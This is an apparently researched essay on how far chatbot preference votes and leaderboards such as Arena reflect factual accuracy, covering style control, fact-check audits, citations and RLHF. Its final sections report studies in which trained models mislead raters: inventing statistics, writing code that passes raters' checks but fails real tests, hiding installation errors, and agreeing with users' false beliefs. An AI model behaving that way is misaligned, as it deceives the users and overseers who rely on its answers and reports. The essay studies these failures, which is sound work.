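Adjusting for formatting did slightly worse than not adjusting on all seven benchmarks, but each decrease could be due to chance. For the Epoch index, the plausible range for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054. The seven results are not independent tests, because many of the same models appear in several rows, so seven decreases out of seven are weaker evidence of a pattern than they would otherwise be. The full adjustment did worse on six benchmarks and better on one, and none of these differences was clear either.

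The Epoch comparison doesn't establish that style control is useless. It didn't include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the live leaderboard, so it can't show whether those moves were right. FrontierMath also tests advanced mathematics, so scores on it are weak evidence of whether a model gives the right opening year for a museum. Style control could make the ranking a better guide to everyday accuracy without bringing it closer to FrontierMath results.

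Even so, this is the most direct test of the adjustment so far, and it gave no evidence that adjusted rankings are closer to the truth. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, which switches style control on by default, so he had no obvious reason to want this result. Huang and colleagues also found no benefit. Among their ten chatbots, vote scores had a 0.73 correlation with progress on benchmarks before adjustment and 0.72 after.

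Benchmark scores can also misrepresent accuracy. One chatbot scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, mainly because it left out the required last line in 1,504 of its 1,584 answers. A human reader might not have cared about the missing line.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish both rankings, and that someone run an experiment showing voters the same content with different formatting. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much of the link between formatting and votes is bias. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of this kind.

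### How Arena checks facts

Style control tries to remove the influence of features that might hide errors. Arena's factuality ranking looks for the errors themselves.

Arena takes a random sample of battles, its name for comparisons between two answers. Software splits each answer into claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would keep a claim about the president's age, but not one about whether the president is doing a good job or about the age of a character in a story the chatbot made up.

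AI agents with search tools then check each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena uses several of these agents per claim and corrects their estimates using claims it has already verified, so that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 should be true.

Each answer's factuality is the average probability of its claims. Arena turns the difference between two answers into a result between 0 and 1:

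result for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p_A − p_B) / T))

Here p_A and p_B are the two averages, and T is a constant that Arena sets so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Suppose A makes five claims with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.10, and B makes two with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95. A's average is 0.79 and B's is 0.96. With an illustrative T of 0.2, A would score about 0.30 and B about 0.70. B wins even though A made four claims that are probably true and B only two.

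Arena then looks for the scores that best fit the votes and the fact-checks together. It minimizes

0.75 × (penalty for mispredicting votes) + 0.25 × (penalty for mispredicting fact-checks)

plus a small term that keeps scores from becoming extreme. If two models met only each other, and A won 60% of the votes but averaged 0.40 on the fact-checks, the combined win rate would be 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 55%. A's lead would fall from 70 points to 35.

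Arena says that models which are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". Because fact-checks have a 25% weight, this is plausible when the leading models are close on votes, but less so when they are far apart. A model that leads its rival by 10 rating points on votes would lose its lead if its fact-check average fell below about 0.46, but a model that won 60% of the votes would keep its lead unless that average fell below 0.20.

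### What happens when an answer makes no claims

Arena's factuality rules don't penalize a chatbot for refusing to answer or for saying something vague:

| Checkable claims | How the battle counts for factuality |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | Arena compares their averages |
| Only one does, and they are true on the whole | a tie |
| Only one does, and they are false on the whole | a loss for the answer that made them |
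| Neither does | it doesn't count, but the vote still does |

A refusal can therefore beat a wrong answer or tie with a right one but never lose, so only the votes count against it. Arena also describes its checks as "very pedantic", and says that only someone facing extremely high stakes would prefer a short, entirely true answer to a much more informative one that is 90% true.

The averages give every claim equal weight. A wrong drug dose counts as much as a wrong founding date for the company that makes the drug, although a user would care more about the dose.

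### What the audit found

Arena checked more than two million claims, about 1.3 million from 130,000 battles in its main text arena and 700,000 from 40,000 battles in its search arena, where models can look things up. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of text arena battles and 88% of search arena battles. Answers contained about five such claims on average in the text arena and nearly ten in the search arena.

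Arena estimates that 87% of the claims in the text arena and 89% of those in the search arena were true. These rates apply to single claims. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims at the text arena's rate would have about a 50% chance of containing no false ones, and an answer with ten claims at the search arena's rate would have a 31% chance. Real errors probably cluster in the same answers, so the share of answers without errors is likely higher. Still, many voters must have been comparing answers that contained at least one false claim.

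Arena automatically sends questions that seem to need the web to the search arena. Because the two arenas get different questions, the two-point difference between the search figures also doesn't measure how much access to search improves accuracy.

Across models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT models and Grok generally gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models generally fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

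When two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one will usually rank lower on the other, just as the tallest students in a class are unlikely to be its best swimmers. So if the models that top a preference leaderboard rank lower on accuracy, that doesn't necessarily mean that making a model likeable makes it less truthful.

The trend over time is more worrying, because companies can evidently win more votes without making their answers more accurate. Preference scores have risen at nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. Google's Gemini 2.5 models remained more factual than their successors.

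### From a correlation between models to a single vote

The weak correlation is between the average scores of whole models. Those averages could be almost unrelated even if every voter noticed every false claim, so the correlation doesn't prove that voters ignore errors.

Suppose that two models each make five claims per answer, and that 89% of one model's claims are true and 86% of the other's. The better model makes only 0.15 fewer false claims per answer on average. Suppose also that its answer is more accurate in 20% of battles, less accurate in 14% and equally accurate in the rest. If voters always choose the more accurate answer and split evenly when accuracy is equal, the better model wins 53% of votes and leads by 21 points. In the worked example above, a typical difference in length accounted for 43 points. Differences in length could therefore hide the effect of accuracy on the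 ranking, even if voters noticed every difference in accuracy.

The opposite mistake is also possible. As with patients' ratings of hospitals, the correlation could be strong even if voters noticed nothing.

A direct test would use only the battles where one answer is clearly more accurate and count how often voters choose it. Jung and colleagues did this for mathematical questions on Arena and found that voters chose the more accurate answer 74% of the time. Arena could do the same for ordinary factual claims, because its audit has both votes and fact-checks for many thousands of battles on other subjects. It would also need to compare answers of similar length, since longer answers can contain more errors and also tend to win votes.

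If the checker makes errors at the same rates for every model and checks enough claims, its errors hardly change the correlation between measured accuracy and preference. Suppose it rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones. A model whose claims are 90% true would then appear to be 87.5% accurate, and one whose claims are 86% true would appear to be 84.5% accurate. The gap shrinks from four points to three, but the order stays the same.

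Errors that affect some models more than others are worse. A model that gives specialized details may make many true claims that are hard to confirm online. If the checker rejects 10% of its true claims instead of 5%, a model that is 90% accurate will appear to be 83% accurate. If voters like specialized detail, this would make preference and factuality look less closely related than they are. Arena's correction of the probabilities doesn't rule this out, because estimates can be right on average across all claims and still too low for one model. Arena's description of the method doesn't include an error rate for the finished checker.

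The audit also covers only part of what can be wrong with an answer. It excludes claims that can't be checked online, such as a chatbot's statement that it ran a user's tests and they all passed. It doesn't count omissions either, as when an answer about a medicine makes five true claims but doesn't mention a dangerous interaction. Models may be more or less accurate on the excluded claims, so the 87% figure may not hold for everything a chatbot says.

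The audit leaves out claims that no web search could confirm, so the correlation it finds between votes and accuracy could be too low or too high. It could be too low if voters are good at catching errors about their own code or family, or too high if models invent the most where nothing can be checked.

### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 individual Arena votes, rather than whole models, and disagreed with 52% of the votes. The company sells expert ratings, so it benefits if developers lose faith in votes from the public.

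Surge AI describes two of the votes. In one, the winning answer misplaced a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117, so swapping them would make the batter overflow or the cake come out thin. Surge AI says the voter chose this answer because it looked more confident, but doesn't say how it knows that.

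The examples show that voters sometimes reward a false claim, but the 52% figure can't show how often they vote badly without more information. Surge AI doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or whether they looked up the facts. If it picked votes that already looked suspicious, the figure can't be applied to the rest. A random sample would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way.

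Above all, the figure in the essay's heading, "52% Wrong", is a rate of disagreement, not error. Many questions on Arena have no right answer. For example, two sensible people can disagree about which of two birthday poems is better. Even the Berkeley students who checked facts for Chiang and colleagues disagreed with each other in 10% to 21% of cases.

The meaning of Surge AI's 52% disagreement figure also depends on how it counted ties. If it excluded tied votes and its reviewers always chose one answer, coin flips would produce 50% disagreement, so Arena's votes would be no better than chance at predicting which answer the reviewers preferred. Even allowing for the large gaps in quality between the models that Chiang and colleagues compared, that would be hard to reconcile with their study, in which votes agreed with individual students at least 72.8% of the time.

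If Surge AI included "tie" and "both are bad", a disagreement rate of 52% would be clearly better than chance. On the site run by Huang and colleagues, 12% of accepted votes in the first round were ties and 10% were "both are bad". Two people who voted at random in those proportions would disagree about 67% of the time.

Surge AI also says that Arena has no quality control. According to its changelog, Arena began removing votes in September 2025 from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which it took to be arbitrary. Such a filter can catch someone who clicks at random, but it is unlikely to catch a conscientious voter who reads both answers about cake pans and picks the more convincing one without doing the multiplication.

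## How citations and recent information affect ratings

Few voters will calculate the areas of two cake pans to check an answer before choosing it. More might read a sentence that the answer quotes from a baking guide, and others may notice only that it cites one.

### Judging support instead of truth

In 2021, OpenAI tried using quoted sources to help raters judge answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to use a simple text browser. The model searched Bing, opened pages, copied out passages, and wrote an answer that cited them. Raters made about 21,500 comparisons between answers with their references attached. They could check whether the passages supported the answer without researching the subject themselves.

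Nakano and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to tell whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Researchers can also write clearer instructions for judging support, so raters agree more often. In the formula d + (1 − d)s, a quotation should raise d, the share of raters who notice an error, if the passage is representative and the rater reads it.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested GopherCite, a DeepMind model that software forced to quote its sources word for word. Raters marked an answer as "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and as "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best version met both standards on 80% of 115 factual questions from Google searches and on 67% of 121 requests for explanations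 from Reddit.

The same experiment shows that these raters paid attention to the quotations. For the 115 factual questions, Menick and colleagues also showed raters the reference answers and varied the evidence. Raters marked 83.5% of these answers as plausible and supported when the evidence was a paragraph that a human annotator had chosen, but only 3.5% when it was a random sentence from the same Wikipedia article. People can evidently judge a citation well if they can see the passage and are asked about it.

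### An answer can be supported and false

When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues give this as an example of the model quoting an unreliable source. If a web page makes that claim, a rater can correctly say that the page supports the answer, even though the answer is false.

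To try to prevent this, GopherCite told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. This rule doesn't help when raters don't know that an answer is false.

Both teams tested their systems on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. WebGPT's best version gave true answers 75% of the time and did better than GPT-3, while GopherCite showed no improvement in truthfulness. Menick and colleagues explain that a document can support an answer that isn't true, for example if the document describes a fictional world. OpenAI had told its raters to look for trustworthy sources, while GopherCite used whatever documents Google returned, which may account for some of the difference. But assessing sources is another hard judgement for raters. Nakano and colleagues say they had to make difficult decisions about which sources to trust, and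 they don't expect everyone to agree with them.

The WebGPT paper warns that its method rewards a model for finding references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't represent the evidence fairly. WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a page that supports a particular false claim. At least one of 64 independent attempts would then find such a page 96% of the time. A rater shown that answer would see a genuine quotation but none of the pages that contradict the claim.

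### Useful answers with poor citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four commercial chatbots that searched the web and cited what they found. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test first rated how helpful and informative each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then checked the citations against the cited pages.

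| System | Perceived usefulness | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and the share of citations that support the sentences they are attached to. Correlating the four averages in the table gives the same figure, so it appears to be based on four systems rather than thousands of individual answers. With only four points, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time.

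Liu and colleagues think the correlation arises because some systems copied closely from the pages they cited, so it doesn't mean that raters like bad citations. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but it didn't answer the question, so raters had good reason to find the answer less useful.

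YouChat had the highest rating for usefulness, although only about one in nine of its sentences were fully supported by their citations. Raters gave that score before they checked any citations, and visitors to a leaderboard might similarly vote without opening any links. The scores don't show that raters accepted false claims, however, because a sentence without a supporting citation may still be true.

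### Votes for more citations

Arena later collected votes on chatbots with web search. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks in spring 2025. They added the difference in the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry formula, just as style control adds length. The coefficient was 0.209, so an answer that had more citations by a typical margin would win about 55% of otherwise even contests.

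To test whether the content of citations affected ratings, the researchers had an AI model split answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. They did this for about 100 English conversations of each type, such as factual questions or requests for recommendations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

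If many voters had opened the links, supporting citations should have helped much more than irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence people. That is a reasonable reading, but a vote for an answer with irrelevant citations isn't necessarily a vote for a false claim. The irrelevant citations included some to pages loosely related to the claim and some for claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. An answer with more cited claims may also tell the reader more.

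The number of citations can also reflect how widely a model searched. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that took in more search results won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for a version that took in fewer. Versions that took in more results also tended to cite more. Some voters who appear to favor citations may therefore be favoring better research.

### Votes for fewer but more diverse citations

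Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, report what looks like the opposite result. Most of their data, 12,249 pairs of answers, came from SciArena, a site where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations with a formula for entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3. An answer that cites one paper five times and three others once each has a diversity of about 1.5.

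An answer's chance of winning was 1.78 points higher when its citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's, and 3.55 points lower when it had one standard deviation more citations. The researchers found the same pattern in ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions, where diversity raised the chance by 11.7 points and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5. This dataset had only 169 pairs, and the plausible effect of the number of citations ranged from a loss of 12.9 points to almost zero.

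ResearchQA's raters also penalized answers whose numbered citations didn't match the list of references at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Raters can notice these mismatches by comparing the numbers with the list, without opening a paper.

### Why the two results differ

The analyses conflict partly because they hold different things constant. When an answer cites a paper it hasn't already cited, the number and diversity of its citations usually both rise. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of more citations at the same level of diversity, which often means citing the same papers again. They also controlled for the answers' length and share of unique content. Repetition can't explain the whole effect, because by their estimates an answer one standard deviation higher in both number and diversity would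 still do about 1.8 points worse.

A simpler analysis of SciArena's votes shows how much the controls matter. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who run the site, found a small positive coefficient of 0.039 for the number of citations. The table converts the coefficients into the chance of winning an otherwise even contest, assuming both sites scale a typical difference the way Arena's style control does.

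| What the answer has more of | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 55% | 51% |
| Supporting citations | 57% | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 57% | 46% (includes contradicting ones) |

Even without the extra controls, the number of citations mattered much less on SciArena than on Search Arena. One reason may be that SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages from the literature, so extra citations don't show that a model searched more widely. In Search Arena, competing models may have found different pages, so one answer may have had better information.

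The studies also drew on different raters. SciArena's first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training, while Search Arena took votes from any visitor. The researchers preferred supporting citations and marked answers down for irrelevant or contradicting ones, which suggests that they read more critically than Search Arena's voters. They may have opened the papers or known the literature well enough to notice when a citation didn't fit. Zhao and colleagues have an interest in this contrast, because they present it as evidence that votes on their own site, SciArena, are more reliable. In both studies, an AI model decided which citations counted as supporting.

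All these results are correlations, as Hou and colleagues stress. To test whether citations cause people to prefer an answer, researchers could keep its text the same and change only the citations. Hou and colleagues did this with four AI judges. False publication dates and scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. When the researchers swapped the web addresses so that titles led to the wrong pages, the drop was only 2 to 4 points and was statistically significant for only two judges. The judges couldn't open the pages, and human voters who don't follow links would have just as little chance of noticing the swap.

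### When a recent date helps

Citations often include a date, which raters can see easily, just as Brackstone says users can easily see how timely official statistics are. Raters usually can't see whether the cited fact is still true. For example, astronomers reduced their count of planets in the solar system to eight when they reclassified Pluto in 2006, and the count hasn't changed since.

| Answer and source | Case |
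|---|---|
| Eight, from an astronomy page updated this year | recent and right |
| Nine, from a blog post written this year | recent and wrong |
| Eight, from a report of the 2006 decision | old and still right |
| Nine, from a 1998 encyclopedia | outdated |

A rater who always prefers the newer source will correctly choose this year's astronomy page over an older encyclopedia, but will also wrongly choose a newer blog post over a report from 2006. If both answers cite pages from this year, the dates don't help the rater choose between them.

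The date is more useful when the facts change quickly. Suppose an answer was correct five years ago. If facts of its kind have a 1% chance of changing each year, it has about a 95% chance of still being correct, which makes it more likely to be right than a new answer with a 90% chance. If such facts have a 20% chance of changing each year, the old answer has only about a 33% chance of still being correct. It therefore makes sense to prefer recent information about football managers, but much less so for the boiling point of ethanol.

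### Evidence on recency

There is little direct evidence on how recency affects votes. Hou and colleagues estimated how the age of the papers cited in SciArena's answers affected researchers' choices. Researchers were slightly more likely to choose answers with older citations, by 0.66 points for one standard deviation of age, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a 0.33-point preference for newer citations to a 1.66-point preference for older ones. This is good evidence against a strong preference for newer papers among these raters.

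The data provide less evidence about how people react to very old information, because half of the citations were to papers from 2023 or later and about 80% were to papers published after 2019. Both models worked from the same passages, so their citations probably often had similar dates. Scientists may also have good reason to prefer the original study to a recent paper that repeats its result.

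The analysis of sources in Search Arena is less direct. After controlling for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse. The coefficient was −0.071, which would lower the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 48%. Answers citing technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better.

The researchers read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia may be too broad for some questions and too slow to update for others. In one example about sports news, the voter sensibly chose an answer that cited a news outlet's more current coverage. But the Wikipedia coefficient doesn't measure the age of the information, since some Wikipedia articles change within minutes of an event and a blog post may be years old. It also doesn't show that voters chose more accurate answers, because a newer source, such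 as a TikTok video, can still be wrong.

Miroyan and colleagues also compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Arena's text arena, where they hid the citations. Of 544 votes, 143 favored the version with search, 156 favored the one without it, and the rest were ties. On factual questions, however, people significantly preferred the version with search. They evidently liked something about its answers besides the citations, perhaps more current information. The researchers also mention precise figures, names and dates, which can impress a reader whether or not the facts are new.

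None of these comparisons checked whether the time-sensitive facts in the answers were still true, so they can't separate a preference for current facts from a preference for answers that look current. An experiment could separate them by showing raters both current and outdated answers, each written in a version that looks current and one that doesn't, with the same length and layout. It would need an up-to-date answer key. When Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite with reference answers, the references came from 2018 Wikipedia, while the model could use the web as it was at the time of the study. If the answer to a question had changed since 2018, the reference answer would have been wrong, and a rater who preferred the model's newer answer would have been right.

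## What happens when models are trained to win ratings

A preference rating that is a good guide to correctness can become a poor one once a company trains a model on it. Training makes low-scoring answers rarer and high-scoring answers more common, so it removes the errors that raters notice but not the ones they miss. If some wrong answers score higher than correct ones, the model learns to give more of those wrong answers.

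Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a formula for what RLHF does in the ideal case:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", the score comes from the reward model, and β is the strength of the training. Real training only approximates this result.

As an invented example, suppose a model's correct answers to a question score 1, its obviously wrong answers score −1, and its convincingly wrong answers score 1.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters prefer a convincingly wrong answer to a correct one 62% of the time. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one.

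| Strength (β) | Correct | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | Correct outscores wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 95% |
| 1 | 87.7% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 61% |
| 4 | 80.2% | under 0.1% | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 16.8% | under 0.1% | 83.2% | under 0.1% |

Before training, the scores agree with correctness 95% of the time. Light training on those scores makes the model much more accurate, but heavy training makes most of its answers wrong, even though the raters' standards never change. The average score rises in every row, from 0.25 to 1.42, so a developer who watched only the scores would think the model was steadily improving.

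The harm in this example comes entirely from the 2% of answers that are wrong and convincing. Without them, stronger training would only help. The effect in practice depends on how often models produce such answers and how strongly developers train models to win ratings.

### A robot hand and a copying summarizer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots using non-experts' choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters couldn't judge the distance from a flat image, and OpenAI fixed this by adding lines that made depth visible. OpenAI warns in the post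 that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize texts, using about 60,000 choices in which a Scale AI worker picked the best of four summaries. The trained models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the text but skipped irrelevant openings. Workers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the text.

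The instructions told workers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some workers also looked for copied sentences as a quick check that a summary was accurate, which was sensible because a copied sentence does report what the text says. Training on the resulting ratings made the output less like a summary but not false. A quick check is more dangerous when false answers can also pass it. For example, a chatbot can add irrelevant citations to its claims, and Search Arena's voters rewarded these almost as much as supporting ones.

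Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose choices trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to please those people, but it doesn't show that they were judging the right thing.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human ratings makes its errors harder for people to catch. The study used a reading task and a programming task because researchers can check the answers to both.

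In the reading task, a version of Meta's Llama 2 answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (about 3,800 English words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways. One used a judge model that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments, and the other used a reward model built from Arena votes.

In the programming task, a small coding model wrote Python solutions, which counted as correct if they passed all the official tests, an average of 34. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated what raters do. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between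 raters' verdicts and actual correctness.

The raters had relevant skills. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For programming, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. The researchers had already dropped 10 candidates for each task for poor work in a practice round. Raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

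True correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. Raters' verdicts changed as follows:

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judge of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

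The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first experiment, raters rejected 59% of the model's wrong answers from before training and 35% of those from after. Their overall error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than a coin toss would give.

Raters stayed careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on both versions' answers to the reading questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the training, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

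Raters' comments help explain what had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one argument about open-access journals, the trained version made up statistics about the economic benefits, and a rater accepted the wrong answer because of them. The original version sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which raters noticed at once.

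Programs written by the trained model had fewer of the bugs that raters look for first. They were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

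Wen and colleagues also trained both models directly on true correctness. The models became more accurate, and raters' false acceptances rose much less than under the other signals. Approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, training did not reward the model for good explanations, so raters often said they were unsure even when its answer was right. A developer relying on approval would have seen little sign that these models were better.

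### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result may come from major bugs in the training code. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

During training, the code cut each reading passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and in about 88% of cases it judged that it wasn't. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they couldn't have recognized the right answer. The model being trained usually couldn't work it out either, so it could raise its score only by arguing better. In the programming task, the code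 cut off the end of the problem description about a third of the time.

Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, describes a rerun of the reading experiment with the reward model built from Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. In their repeat of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. That no longer happened, so the newer model or the new instructions must explain part of the difference.

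Wen's team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, to represent raters who don't have time to check a long article. The team said it had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and added that many developers shorten texts to save computing power.

The paper described its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline" without mentioning the cuts to the source text. A developer who wants right answers would not normally hide necessary text from the model, although a reward model that can't see the source reasonably imitates a rater who doesn't open it.

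The new run repeated only one of the three experiments. The model became more accurate, but the run used no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would find the remaining errors easier or harder to catch. The original human results are still evidence that raters with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but the size of that increase is a poor guide to normal training.

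### Work that raters cannot see

A chatbot that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work out of the user's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF produces when raters see only part of what a model did. The paper assumes that raters guess the rest and tend to prefer whichever result seems better based on that guess.

When a model is trained to win ratings and the ratings are unlimited, its best strategy is whatever looks best to the raters. Lang and colleagues prove that if this strategy is not actually the best, it has at least one of two faults. Deceptive inflation means that the model makes raters overestimate its work by more than they would overestimate the best possible work. Overjustification means that the model gives up some actual performance to keep raters from underestimating its work.

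The paper's main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 1 to the user and a failed one 0. A user who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. Having to read a long log that proves success lowers the value to the user by 0.1.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the user sees it |
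|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides the error | 0 | 0.8 |
| Succeeds without comment | 1 | 0.8 |
| Succeeds and prints a long log | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on this user's ratings would teach the assistant to hide its failures and to print long logs after every success, although the user would be better off without the logs.

The user here makes a reasonable guess about something they can't see, so paying them more or giving them more time wouldn't help. Showing them the error message would help, just as the lines in the picture helped OpenAI's raters judge the robot's grip.

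Lang and colleagues also found that a developer who knows exactly how raters guess can sometimes correct the ratings afterwards and recover the true values. In other cases, different true values would produce the same ratings, so the developer couldn't tell which values are correct even after collecting more ratings.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, examined a public set of ratings from the AI company Anthropic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such ratings sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Shapira and colleagues report that the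 preference for agreement remained after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Users also seem to like advice that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), had 1,604 people read or hold conversations with AI models about personal conflicts. Participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. The replies also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Because such conflicts seldom have a verifiable answer, the experiment doesn't show whether agreement also raises ratings for false claims.

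Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA, adding a user's mistaken belief to each question, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

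By the same figures, the reward models favored the correction on most questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. A finished model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

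The researchers had told a model to write these answers in one direction or the other, so the 30–40% may not apply to answers a chatbot gives without such instructions. How often the model already makes the mistake also matters. By the formula at the start of this section, if agreement scored one point higher and β were 1, a model that endorses a false belief 20% of the time would do so 40% of the time. With a starting rate of 0.1%, the rate would rise only to about 0.3%.

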